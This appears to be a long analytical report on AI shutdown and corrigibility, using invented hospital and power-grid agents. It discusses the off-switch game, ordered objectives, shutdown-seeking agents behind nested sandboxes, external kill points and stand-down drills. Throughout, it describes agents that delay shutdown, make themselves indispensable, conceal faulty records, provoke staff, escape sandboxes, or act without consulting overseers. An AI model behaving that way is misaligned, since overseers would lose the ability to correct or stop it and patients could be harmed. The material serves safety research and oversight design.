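| Plan | Value if stopped at midnight | Value if it runs through tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Use the charge tonight | 20 | 60 |
| Save it for tomorrow | 10 | 100 |

Using the charge is better if the run ends at midnight, and saving it is better if the run continues. Same-length preferences alone don't settle the choice, so the agent compares Usefulness scores. If there is a 10% chance of a stop at midnight, using the charge scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, and saving it scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. An agent maximising this score saves the charge unless the chance of a stop is above 44%. It can therefore plan for tomorrow without trying to make sure it will still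 be running.

If operators announce that they will shut the agent down at midnight, it changes its plan and uses up the battery's charge before then. The conventional program starts the next day with an empty battery. Customers will still need that energy, but the agent's score doesn't include anything that happens after its shutdown.

Designers could fix this by including the charge left at the handover in the score. If the saved charge is worth 30 to the fallback, saving it becomes worth 40 with a midnight stop, compared with 20 for using it. The agent then saves the charge at either length. For an essential service, the agent's objective has to cover what happens after the agent stops, even though the agent has no preference about when it stops.

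### Absolute priority for the stop command

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that obedience must take absolute priority over the task.

Suppose an agent adds a fixed value for shutting down to the value of its task. If the fixed value is high, the agent shuts down even when people want it to continue, and if it is low, the agent keeps running even when they want it to stop. The value therefore has to depend on the instruction, so that shutting down is good after "shut down" and bad after "carry on".

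No finite penalty for disobeying will always deter an agent that maximises expected value. The agent will accept the penalty if the stakes are high enough, as in the earlier example of a grid agent that predicts a blackout.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that disobedience has to be infinitely worse than any loss in the task. This violates the *Archimedean property*, which roughly means that enough small gains can add up to more than any large one. They instead use *lexicographic* preferences, under which the agent compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only if they tie. The agent therefore always prefers to obey, even if that risks a blackout that disobeying would prevent.

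Benavoli and colleagues suggest that the same rule could place a developer's standing instructions above a user's messages. They also warn that an agent can't easily learn such a ranking from examples of human preferences. In every low-stakes test, an agent that gives the stop command large but finite weight would behave the same as one that always puts it first.

### Nayebi's ordered objectives

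A finite penalty is enough if the task's value has an upper limit. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses this fact to combine five separate objectives, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

1. *Deference*: wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. *Switch access*: leave the off switch working.
3. *Truthfulness*: say only what is true.
4. *Low impact*: avoid actions that close off future options.
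5. *Task*: do the ordinary work.

In each round, the agent can act without asking, wait for a person's reply, or switch itself off. Waiting scores +1 on deference, and both alternatives score −1, so failing to wait costs twice the weight of deference. The most the agent could gain elsewhere is twice the weight of truthfulness, once the weight of low impact, and 2B times the weight of the task. B is the limit on the task's value, which can lie anywhere between −B and B. Waiting already leaves the switch alone, so switch access can't favour acting. Halving both sides gives the requirement:

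deference > truthfulness + ½ × low impact + B × task

Suppose B is 10 and the weights are 60 for truthfulness, 50 for low impact and 1 for the task. The weight for deference must then be above 60 + 25 + 10 = 95. Nayebi proves that if the other weights also meet similar requirements, the agent always waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. Another theorem covers longer runs in which the agent creates other agents.

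The bound on the task means someone has to decide that no blackout or death counts for more than B. The agent will treat any two disasters beyond that limit as equally bad, which makes the agent less useful for choosing between a local power cut and a national one.

Training only approximates an objective, so Nayebi also derives an upper limit on how often a trained agent breaks the rules. The limit rises in proportion to the errors and falls as the gaps between the weights widen. However, it depends on the largest error in any possible situation, which nobody can currently measure for a language model. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever break the rules, although auditors can check a limited number of steps. A hospital therefore still needs a way to revoke the agent's access from outside.

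Waiting for approval suits the hospital agent's medication orders, which a doctor has to approve anyway. The grid agent can't wait for a reply every four seconds. Its operators could approve a plan for the next hour, but the proof wouldn't cover what the agent did within that hour.

Approval also doesn't guarantee a good result. An appendix to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), another version of the paper, gives an example in which acting is worth −2, not acting is worth −1, and the person in charge approves everything. The agent waits, tells the truth and follows the person's decision, but it does harm every time. A doctor who confirms forty prepared orders in a minute is approving them in much the same way.

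Nayebi shows that the agent does no net harm if the person supervising it refuses whenever acting would be worse than not acting, and if shutdown has an expected value of zero or more. The second condition may not hold at 02:00 in a ward that depends on the hospital agent. Careful supervision wouldn't fix this, because acting and shutting down could both be harmful.

### When obeying at once would harm patients

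In the earlier example, the hospital agent has ordered the patient's drip to end but hasn't yet ordered the insulin injection. If the stop command has absolute priority and means "stop immediately", the agent has to stop between the two orders. Ordering the injection would take only another second, but no benefit to the patient can outweigh disobeying the command, however briefly.

Ranking patients above the command to stop would bring back the original problem. A hospital always has patients who might suffer if the agent stops, so the agent could cite them to delay every stop.

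A better option is to define two commands. "Halt" could end all activity at once, which is right for the merged patient records. On "hand over", the agent could complete or cancel unfinished changes, update its list of pending work and stop within ten seconds. Both commands would have absolute priority, and staff would choose between them. For the grid agent, "hand over" would reduce the battery's output over ten minutes while the conventional program takes over, and "halt" would immediately switch the battery to a local rule.

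The definition of "hand over" has to be narrow. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if someone shuts it down halfway through constructing a building. Letting go of the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking down the half-finished building could keep parts of the agent running for days. An agent with a broad duty to clean up could therefore delay its shutdown without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the hospital's record system should enforce the ten-second limit itself and reject everything except the permitted actions. Carey and Everitt say that an electricity network may also be dangerous to switch off directly, and they want shutdown to include a responsible return of control to the user.

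Absolute priority causes a different problem if it also covers keeping the stop button working. Every extra test makes the hospital agent slightly more certain that the button works. If that certainty outranks all patient care, the agent should keep testing the button instead of assigning beds. Soares and colleagues warn against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" for this reason. Designers could limit the agent to one test an hour, but they would then be deciding how much patient care to give up for a working button.

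### Agents that aim at shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson explore making shutdown an agent's goal instead of making the agent accept shutdown. An agent that can reach its own off button would press it, and one that became able to escape human control would use that ability to shut down instead of harming people. They describe this goal as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

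Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, explains how such an agent could still do useful work. Its primary goal is to shut down and its secondary goal is to do the job people want done, so its best option is to work as long as it can't reach the shutdown button. Alternatively, people can promise to shut it down if it does the job reasonably well. A hospital could use this version by ending the agent's run every morning at 07:00, when enough staff are present for a handover. But the agent would then benefit from making the night look successful until 07:00, even if a record it had merged caused harm at noon.

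For the first version, Conitzer proposes two nested sandboxes, which are enclosures that restrict what a program can reach. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is weak enough that any worrying ability would let the agent escape it. The off button lies between the two. For example, designers could set up a public web page that shuts the agent down if anyone visits it. An agent that gained unrestricted internet access, or learned to manipulate people into visiting a page, could use that ability to shut itself down at once.

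The wording of the goal matters because an agent that aims only to press the shutdown button might find a way to press it and keep running, while one that aims only to be off might choose a destructive way to shut down. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the agent aims to shut itself down by pressing the button. Training may still produce an agent with a different goal. An agent with an older instruction to complete every objective might also postpone its shutdown until it had finished its secondary job.

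Soares and colleagues raised the best-known worry about such agents. An agent that wants to shut down but can't press its own button might do deliberate harm so that people press it. The hospital agent could merge the records of patients who share a name until staff lost confidence in it. The problem would be worse in a hospital that depended heavily on its agent. Under the earlier stopping rule, a hospital that would lose little by stopping its agent acted on a 5% suspicion of a dangerous fault, while one that would lose a lot waited until 30%. An agent in the second hospital would have to cause more alarm before anyone switched it off.

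Goldstein and Robinson argue that the agent's incentive to provoke people into shutting it down is not so serious a problem. Easy access to the shutdown button would remove that incentive, but a hospital agent with such access would shut itself down on its first night. Conitzer's inner sandbox is meant to make shutdown neither too easy nor too hard for the agent to reach, and its designers would have to judge correctly how difficult to make escape. If alarming the staff were easier than escaping the sandbox, the agent would still have a reason to do harm.

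People may also undo the protection. After the agent shuts itself down, they could restart it behind a stronger inner sandbox to get their work done, and repeat this each time it escapes. Conitzer warns that this would defeat the purpose unless they first studied what had happened. A hospital with 40 patients waiting for beds would be under heavy pressure to restart the agent before studying the escape.

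Conitzer also describes an agent that never reaches its button and works so well that people become extremely dependent on it, until one day it finds a way to shut down. The basic argument for these agents, that a capable one does no harm by switching itself off, doesn't hold for the grid agent. If it stopped during the evening peak, operators would have no warning and perhaps only seconds to respond, so their fallback would need to be running already.

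## The off-switch game and deference to human judgement

The proposals in the previous section give an agent fixed preferences about obeying, stopping or how long it runs. Another approach leaves the agent uncertain about its objective. If the agent isn't sure what people want but expects their decision to reflect it, it has a reason for *deference*, which means letting them decide.

### The game

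Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study deference with a model in which the agent moves first and has three choices:

- *Act*: carry out an action without giving a person the chance to stop it. The result is worth U.
- *Switch itself off*: this is worth 0.
- *Defer*: propose the action and wait. The person either lets the agent go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

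The agent and the person want the same thing, but only the person knows U. The agent has to work with probabilities.

A person who never makes mistakes allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the agent off, so deferring always gives the better of the two results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the other choices. Deferring is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is nearly sure the action is good.

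Deferring to a person helps the agent only if the person's decision depends on U. If people pressed the switch at random, the agent would learn nothing about its action from being switched off, and it would do at least as well by deciding for itself whether to act or switch off.

### Moving a patient at night

Suppose the hospital agent could free a bed for an emergency admission by moving a patient with dementia to another ward at 02:00. It estimates a 70% chance that staff would want this, in which case the move is worth 10, and a 30% chance that they would rather not disturb the patient, in which case the move is worth −20.

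Acting: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

Deferring to a person who never errs: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Now suppose that the person gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the move is good or bad:

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−20) = 7 − 13e

Deferring is better than acting as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%, so this agent does better by deferring even to a supervisor who is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

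### When shutdown has a cost

In a hospital that depends on its agent, switching it off at 02:00 does harm. If that harm is 8, being off is worth −8 and deferring is worth

0.7 × [10(1 − e) − 8e] + 0.3 × [−8(1 − e) − 20e] = 4.6 − 16.2e

Acting is still worth 1, so deferring is now better only if e is below about 22%.

The theorem still holds, since deferring to a person who judges perfectly is worth 4.6. But stopping a bad move now saves the agent 12 instead of 20, and stopping a good one loses it 18 instead of 10.

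| Cost of shutdown | Value of deferring | Highest error rate at which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 8 | 4.6 − 16.2e | 22% |
| 15 | 2.5 − 19e | 8% |
| 20 | 1 − 21e | None |

If the harm from shutdown is 20, shutdown is as bad as the unwanted move, so deferring to even a perfect supervisor is no better than acting. Under the stopping rule described earlier, operators also wait for stronger evidence before stopping an agent when stopping it would do more harm. Dependence on an agent increases that harm, so the agent is less likely to ask before acting and people are less likely to stop it.

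The same thing happens in a more realistic model of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and that they approve an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more error-prone person. With β at 5, they approve an action worth 10 about 88% of the time, but one worth 1 only 55% of the time. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out when an agent defers to such a person. If its belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it defers when μ is between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β.

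With σ at 10 and β at 5, that range runs from −10 to 10. A shutdown cost of 8 moves it down to between −18 and 2. If shutdown had no cost, an agent that expects its action to be worth 5 would ask first, but at a cost of 8 it acts without asking.

The problem arises partly because staff in the game can't reject a move without switching the agent off. If they could, rejection would have no downside and the 46% limit would apply again.

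Freedman and Gleave (2022) reach a similar result for a game with many rounds in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent learns what a person wants by interacting with them. In their example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent has one action worth −1 and another worth 1. When the person responds to the bad action by telling the agent to shut down, the agent learns that the action was unwanted but stays on, because it could earn up to 99 in the remaining rounds. Adding a third response, "wait", solves this. The person can then reject an action without ending the game, so an instruction to shut down implies that no other action is worth trying.

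### Slow and overloaded operators

Suppose now that asking has a penalty of 2, because the emergency patient spends longer on a trolley while the system waits for an answer. The supervisor's highest tolerable error rate falls from 46% to 31% if shutdown has no penalty, and from 22% to 10% if shutdown has a penalty of 8. In the second case, acting without asking is better once the penalty for delay exceeds 3.6, even if the supervisor never makes a mistake.

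Overload makes answers less informative as well as slower. If a tired doctor approves every request, deferring gives the same result as acting, only later, so the agent has no reason to ask, and an adaptive agent could learn to stop asking. If the doctor instead rejects every request they don't have time to read, and each rejection shuts the agent down, deferring is worth −8 before counting the delay.

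*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns one penalty when the agent asks and another when the person checks. If the person trusts the agent without checking, asking adds a penalty without changing the result. If they check, asking is worthwhile only if their correction improves the result by more than the two penalties combined.

Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes when they judge long, complicated plans. Breaking a plan into small steps makes each decision easier but requires many more of them. Reviewing an hour of the grid agent's work step by step would take 900 decisions, while a plan covering the whole hour would be hard to assess. Freedman and Gleave also argue that nobody would want an assistant that asked before every action, such as picking up a mug.

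They are somewhat reassured by how their agents fail. An agent that ignores an instruction to shut down usually pauses, gathers information or acts cautiously, and is unlikely to take the action the person has just rejected. That would help in the hospital if the rejected action was a bed move. On a power grid, pausing may be dangerous because demand keeps changing.

### Confidence in the wrong objective

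The agent's reason to defer shrinks as it becomes more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. If the hospital agent is 99% sure that staff want the patient moved, acting has an expected value of 9.7. If shutdown has a value of 0, deferring to a person who never errs is worth 9.9, and deferring to a fallible person is better than acting only if their error rate is below 2%. If shutdown has a value of −8, the error rate must be below 0.7%.

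An agent that is completely certain of U should defer only to a person who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this conclusion in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. But an agent with a mistaken objective may treat a competent doctor as if they were as unreliable as the toddler.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* develops this objection. Designers want to be able to correct an agent because they may have made errors in it, and those errors can include the probabilities it starts with. If the hospital agent starts out almost certain that staff don't care about a patient's sleep, it will interpret their objections as mistakes, even though staff are the people best placed to notice that its starting probabilities are wrong.

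Experience can also make an agent too sure of what people want. Gleave describes an agent that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream and treats their request for chocolate as a failure to admit it. A hospital agent that had seen staff approve a thousand bed moves might become just as sure that they would approve the next one, even if the next patient was different.

Designers can't fix this just by making the agent more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also warn that their result assumes the agent can learn about its objective only from the person at the switch. An agent with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. The hospital agent has such a source, because years of records show which moves staff reversed.

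*New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that shutdown should rest on weaker assumptions, such as that one small verified module works correctly. In the hospital, this module could be the part of the record system that cancels the agent's credentials. It would work whatever the agent believed about the staff, though it wouldn't make the shutdown less harmful.

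### Neth's objections

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that even an agent with reasonable beliefs may not defer. The theorem assumes the agent maximises expected value and is certain it will update its probabilities correctly on new evidence. An agent that gives special weight to the worst case can prefer not to learn, because evidence is sometimes misleading. A designer might well want a hospital agent to be cautious in this way. Also, no computer can update exactly on large problems, and an agent that thinks it might update wrongly can sometimes rationally refuse free information.

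Neth also considers an agent that values learning but might receive the wrong answer. In his example, Rob, an AI assistant, wants to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always correct. But Rob might mishear her answer, or Alice might lie or misjudge what she wants. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better by booking without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

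Rob would still benefit from hearing Alice's answer if it could then ignore it. In the theorem, deferring is valuable because it gives the agent information, but it also commits the agent to obeying. With a perfect supervisor, that commitment makes no difference. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said if it were free to ignore her, so listening without obeying is worth 40 and deferring is worth slightly less. Similarly, hospital staff may not be able to stop an agent even if it consults them.

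One reply is that an agent with good reason to think someone is mistaken shouldn't always defer to them. Neth grants that this is sensible if the agent's initial probabilities are reasonable. But the game's appeal was that designers wouldn't have to specify an objective correctly, and specifying the right probabilities is presumably just as hard. He also doubts that failures to defer would be rare enough to ignore, since people often send misleading signals and a single irreversible action could be catastrophic.

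This objection seems strongest where shutdown is harmful. In the bed-move example, the agent tolerated a high error rate of 22%, but it was only 70% sure. A capable agent would usually be much more confident, and an error rate of a few percent would then be enough to stop it from asking.

### Information the human lacks

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the person knows everything relevant. This assumption can fail in a hospital, where the agent may have read a thousand pages of records that the doctor hasn't, while the doctor has spoken to the patient.

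Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that when an agent and a person have different information, the agent may avoid oversight even if the person is perfectly rational and shares its goals. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

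| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person can't tell whether its code is old or new. Their best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The person then knows that any code they are asked about is new, so they can refuse when it would crash their computer. This is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 on average.

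A hospital could use the same principle to reduce approval fatigue. If the agent made routine bed assignments by itself and asked only about risky ones, each question would signal a risk, so staff would read it more carefully. But the agent would then decide which assignments were routine, and staff would never see the risky ones it misclassified as routine.

More information doesn't always make an agent defer more. In a variant of the file example with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but asks less often when they know the full number. The average result improves from 1 to 1.33, but the person has fewer chances to stop the agent. Garber and colleagues also find that letting an agent send one extra message can change it from always asking to almost never asking. But if the agent can communicate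 everything it has observed, there is a best policy in which it always defers. A full handover list is therefore a safer aim than a short summary, although a doctor has limited time to read it.

Their model also lets the value of being off vary with the situation, so it can represent a ward where switching the agent off is harmless at noon but dangerous at 02:00. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* responds to this game with ordered objectives that rank deference above the task, so the agent waits even when acting would give a better result.

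### Several agents at once

Two agents may both act even if each would defer to a human on its own. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control an advertising campaign. Each can launch its campaign, scrap it or ask the marketing manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, so the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The manager knows the true values but sometimes errs.

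The first agent expects these results:

| First agent's choice | Second agent launches | Second agent asks | Second agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Ask | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the second agent scraps its campaign, the first prefers to ask. Otherwise the first prefers to launch, because asking would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. If the first agent launches, the second also does better by launching. Both agents launching without asking is the only stable outcome, meaning that neither gains by changing its choice alone.

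Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that defer individually also defer as a group, however many there are. Even a small departure from this condition can be enough to stop them deferring. With σ and β both at 1, an agent defers if it expects its action to be worth at most 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 therefore defers on its own, but it stops deferring if acting alongside the other agent adds 0.15.

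The effects of actions on a power grid rarely add up so simply. If frequency is low because the grid is 80 megawatts short, either of two 80-megawatt batteries can correct it, but both together will push frequency too high. An agent controlling one battery might act first if it expects the other to respond badly and wants to prevent that response. In the model, the agents choose simultaneously, answer to the same person and can't communicate. Communication between control rooms might prevent the problem, while separate operators with different interests could make it worse.

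### Shutdown instructability

The off-switch game tries to produce good behaviour by giving the agent the right uncertainty. Carey and Everitt instead define what the agent and the people supervising it have to achieve together, whatever the agent's design. Their *shutdown instructability*, which came up briefly earlier, has three conditions:

- *Obedience*: if people request shutdown, the agent and any secondary agents shut down with probability 1.
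- *Vigilance*: people request shutdown whenever the information they have implies that continuing has a lower expected value than stopping. The agent must ensure this with probability 1.
- *Caution*: the expected value of shutting down is at least 0.

Together these guarantee that the agent does no net harm on average. People request a stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the agent obeys, so it continues only when that is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and the caution condition means that always shutting down has a value of at least 0.

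Caution is the condition that matters most for an essential service. Without it, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the hospital agent's errors make continuing worth −6, but the hospital has become so dependent on it that stopping is worth −8. Vigilant staff have no reason to stop it, and it can obey every request and still do harm. Caution requires stopping to be worth at least 0, which rules this case out.

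People set zero at whatever level of outcome they choose to require. A hospital could set it at a night with longer waits for beds but no missed doses, which makes caution close to the requirement for a safe state. However, the condition applies to the average over stops. If 95% of stops are worth 1 and the rest are worth −10, the average is 0.45 and the agent counts as cautious, even though one stop in 20 does serious harm. A hospital would need to check the condition separately for nights, full wards and half-written orders.

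### Whether a hospital or grid can meet the conditions

Obedience is the easiest condition to come close to meeting, because the hospital can revoke the agent's access without its cooperation. Meeting it is harder when there are secondary agents or orders sent to an outside pharmacy, and no real system works with probability 1.

Caution depends on the operators as much as on the agent. The grid agent can keep 20 megawatt-hours in the battery for its fallback, but it can't make engineers maintain the conventional program. For the battery alone, a verified controller and a protected reserve could probably meet the condition during the disturbances they were designed to handle. The hospital could meet the condition for bed assignments if enough staff were ready to take over. It is harder to meet for tonight's insulin orders, because their safety depends on how far the agent has got in its work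 when it stops.

Vigilance is the least realistic condition. It requires people to judge correctly from what they can see, given how the agent really behaves. If the hospital agent conceals wrongly merged records, staff who trust a normal-looking chart can fail this condition without being careless. Carey and Everitt allow people to stop the agent more often than necessary, so staff could compensate by stopping it at the slightest doubt. That works only where stopping the agent does little harm, so a hospital without a good fallback will find vigilance harder too.

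On the grid, a fault can cause damage before an operator reads the alarm. Carey and Everitt describe an alternative, *shutdown alignment*, in which the agent shuts itself down whenever a vigilant person would have requested it. This removes the need for constant supervision but relies on the agent's judgement of what people want. An agent can also meet the definition while disobeying direct instructions. An independent monitor that switches to the fallback at fixed limits would be easier to trust. It could replace human vigilance in detecting low battery charge or abnormal frequency, but not in detecting faults that nobody had thought to measure.

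Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance and caution both depend on what people value. An algorithm that enforced them exactly would need an accurate description of those values, and designers who had one could give it to the agent as its objective. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans and to prefer actions with small or reversible effects. A hospital can apply the second without new research by letting the agent make bed assignments, which staff can undo, and leaving insulin orders to people.

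## Who may stop an agent, where and on what evidence

Staff who notice a fault still need a way to stop the agent and the authority to use it. Neither should depend on the agent's cooperation, because the agent may be malfunctioning or may resist.

### Points of control outside the agent

In an agent built on a language model, the model produces only text, such as a request to cancel a medication order. A separate program, which holds the agent's passwords and digital keys, carries out the request. Perez points out that this program is conventional software, so people can stop it by revoking a key or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. A model's refusal to shut down can have an effect only if the program can still act on it.

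Perez lists six places where people can halt such a system, from the model to the power supply. The table adapts his list to the two invented cases.

| Where people act | Who controls it for the hospital agent | Who controls it for the grid agent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The hospital's IT staff or the record system's vendor | The utility's control-system administrators | Orders and targets already sent stay in force |
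| Tools | The record system's vendor and the outside pharmacy | The owners of the battery and power stations | The program may retry or switch to another tool |
| Network | The hospital's network staff | The utility's network staff | Other systems lose the same connection |
| Server running the agent's program | The hospital or a cloud company | The utility | The program may start again elsewhere |
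| Model | The AI company | The utility, if it runs the policy itself | The program carries on with requests already made |
| Processors and power supply | A cloud company or data centre | The utility | Logs may be lost |

The utility controls most of these points because it can run the learned policy on its own computers. The hospital controls fewer of them. Although its IT staff can revoke the agent's access to patient records in the middle of the night, only the AI company can stop the model, and only the pharmacy can reject an order it has already received.

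Revoking an agent's permissions is usually the best first step, since it works quickly and affects only that agent, while stopping the model would affect every customer who uses it. But one step may not be enough. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, when agents that an institute was testing acted outside the limits of the test, the institute ended the tests and quarantined the computers involved. Later that day, it disabled access to the models for all users.

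With groups of agents, operators can also control the channel the agents use to communicate. Perez notes that in the Hugging Face incident, this was a shared store of software components that the agents were supposed to read but not change. Hospital agents could similarly leave each other messages in the comment fields of patient records, and staff couldn't block that channel without blocking the records too.

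Some researchers propose building processors that run only while the manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing their authorisation. Stopping by default is useful against an agent that nobody can reach, but it is dangerous for an essential service. If a renewal failed at 02:00, a hospital's agent would stop unexpectedly on a full ward, so the scheme would need to give plenty of warning and start the fallback before the authorisation ran out.

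### The NCSC's advice and stand-down drills

On 20 August 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that run highly autonomous agents. The advice followed several incidents, including a government-backed assessment in July that found 19 cases of agents taking autonomous actions involving real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the advice.

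The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that this may take more than ending the agent's process. Organisations should also be able to restrict the agent's network access quickly and cut its connection to the model.

Several other recommendations make such a stop easier. Each agent should have its own identity, the fewest permissions it needs and credentials that expire quickly. Where possible, a separate program should add the credentials to the agent's requests without revealing them to the agent. Staff can then cut off access at that program, and the agent has no copy of the credentials to use elsewhere. The NCSC also advises against relying on prompts alone, or on the safeguards built into a model.

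The strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction allows no outside connection and requires a model that runs on the organisation's own premises. A hospital that met it would no longer risk losing its agent because of an AI company's decision. But the company could no longer stop the model if needed, so the hospital's own staff would have to be able to do so at any hour.

For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends naming the people responsible for an agent and monitoring it in real time. It suggests that organisations first run agents during office hours and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. In May it had already advised organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A hospital therefore needs someone on every shift who can stop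 the agent.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that organisations should not give agents access to their systems until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. It proposes a *stand-down drill*, in which the organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any systems and has stopped acting. Agents that work together have to take the drill together, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do as a group.

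A stand-down drill tests whether the agent has really stopped, unlike the practice runs described earlier, which test whether staff can cope without it. A hospital could hold one in a copy of its record system. Staff would give the agent and its secondary agents some work, order them to stop, try each of their credentials, and watch the logs for an hour. If the agents obeyed, the drill would not show whether the hospital could lock them out. Staff should therefore repeat it, replacing the agent with a script that ignores the order and keeps trying to write to the record. An adaptive agent would need a new drill after each significant change.

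### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that a stop button is only one part of what an organisation needs. Somebody also has to be allowed to press it, and to know when they should. He divides the problem into four questions:

- *Technical affordances*: what can people stop, how quickly, and with what harm to others?
- *Interruption authority*: who may stop it, and over whose objection?
- *Epistemic triggers*: what evidence is enough to justify a stop?
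- *Epistemic standing*: whose knowledge counts in making or contesting that decision?

Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, which works at once. The danger is visible, and no expertise is needed. Stopping the hospital agent may depend on several people. Suppose a night nurse sees two blood groups in one patient's chart. She has the evidence, but the IT technician on call has the means to revoke the agent's access, and a manager at home has the authority to order it. The AI company knows most about how the model tends to fail, but it has a financial interest in keeping the agent running.

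At oil refineries, too, some workers who saw a danger lacked the authority to act on it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. A hospital could copy this rule by letting any nurse report a suspected fault to one named person on each shift, who could stop the agent without asking anyone else.

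Perez notes that hospitals and banks often discover an AI system's failures before its developer does, but can't inspect the model. An airline also depends on a manufacturer, but it has its own engineers and flight data, and independent investigators examine accidents. Perez finds no equivalent check for AI. He wants a hospital's evidence to carry more legal weight, so that a credible report of danger would oblige the regulator to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a set time.

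### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often people stop harmful AI systems. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He excluded incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

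| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents. In the rest, an institution usually stopped it. The least common means was a technical cut-off inside the system, which is the closest thing to a kill switch.

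The 80% includes cases where the harm was over before anyone could react. In one incident, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but under Perez's rules a withdrawal after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop.

Perez also classified whether a stop would have been possible. In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Perez classified no case as impossible to stop even in principle, but "possible" includes stops that would have required technology nobody had built.

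The pattern was the reverse for agentic systems, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. But 15 of those 30 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. Six cases are too few to establish what hospitals lack, but they are a reason not to assume that better laws would be enough. Perez found only two incidents in the whole set where a system resisted being stopped, including one where a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer.

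The coding was less certain for some questions than others. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system and in about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were hard or important, and changed five. He has no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps, which also depends on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

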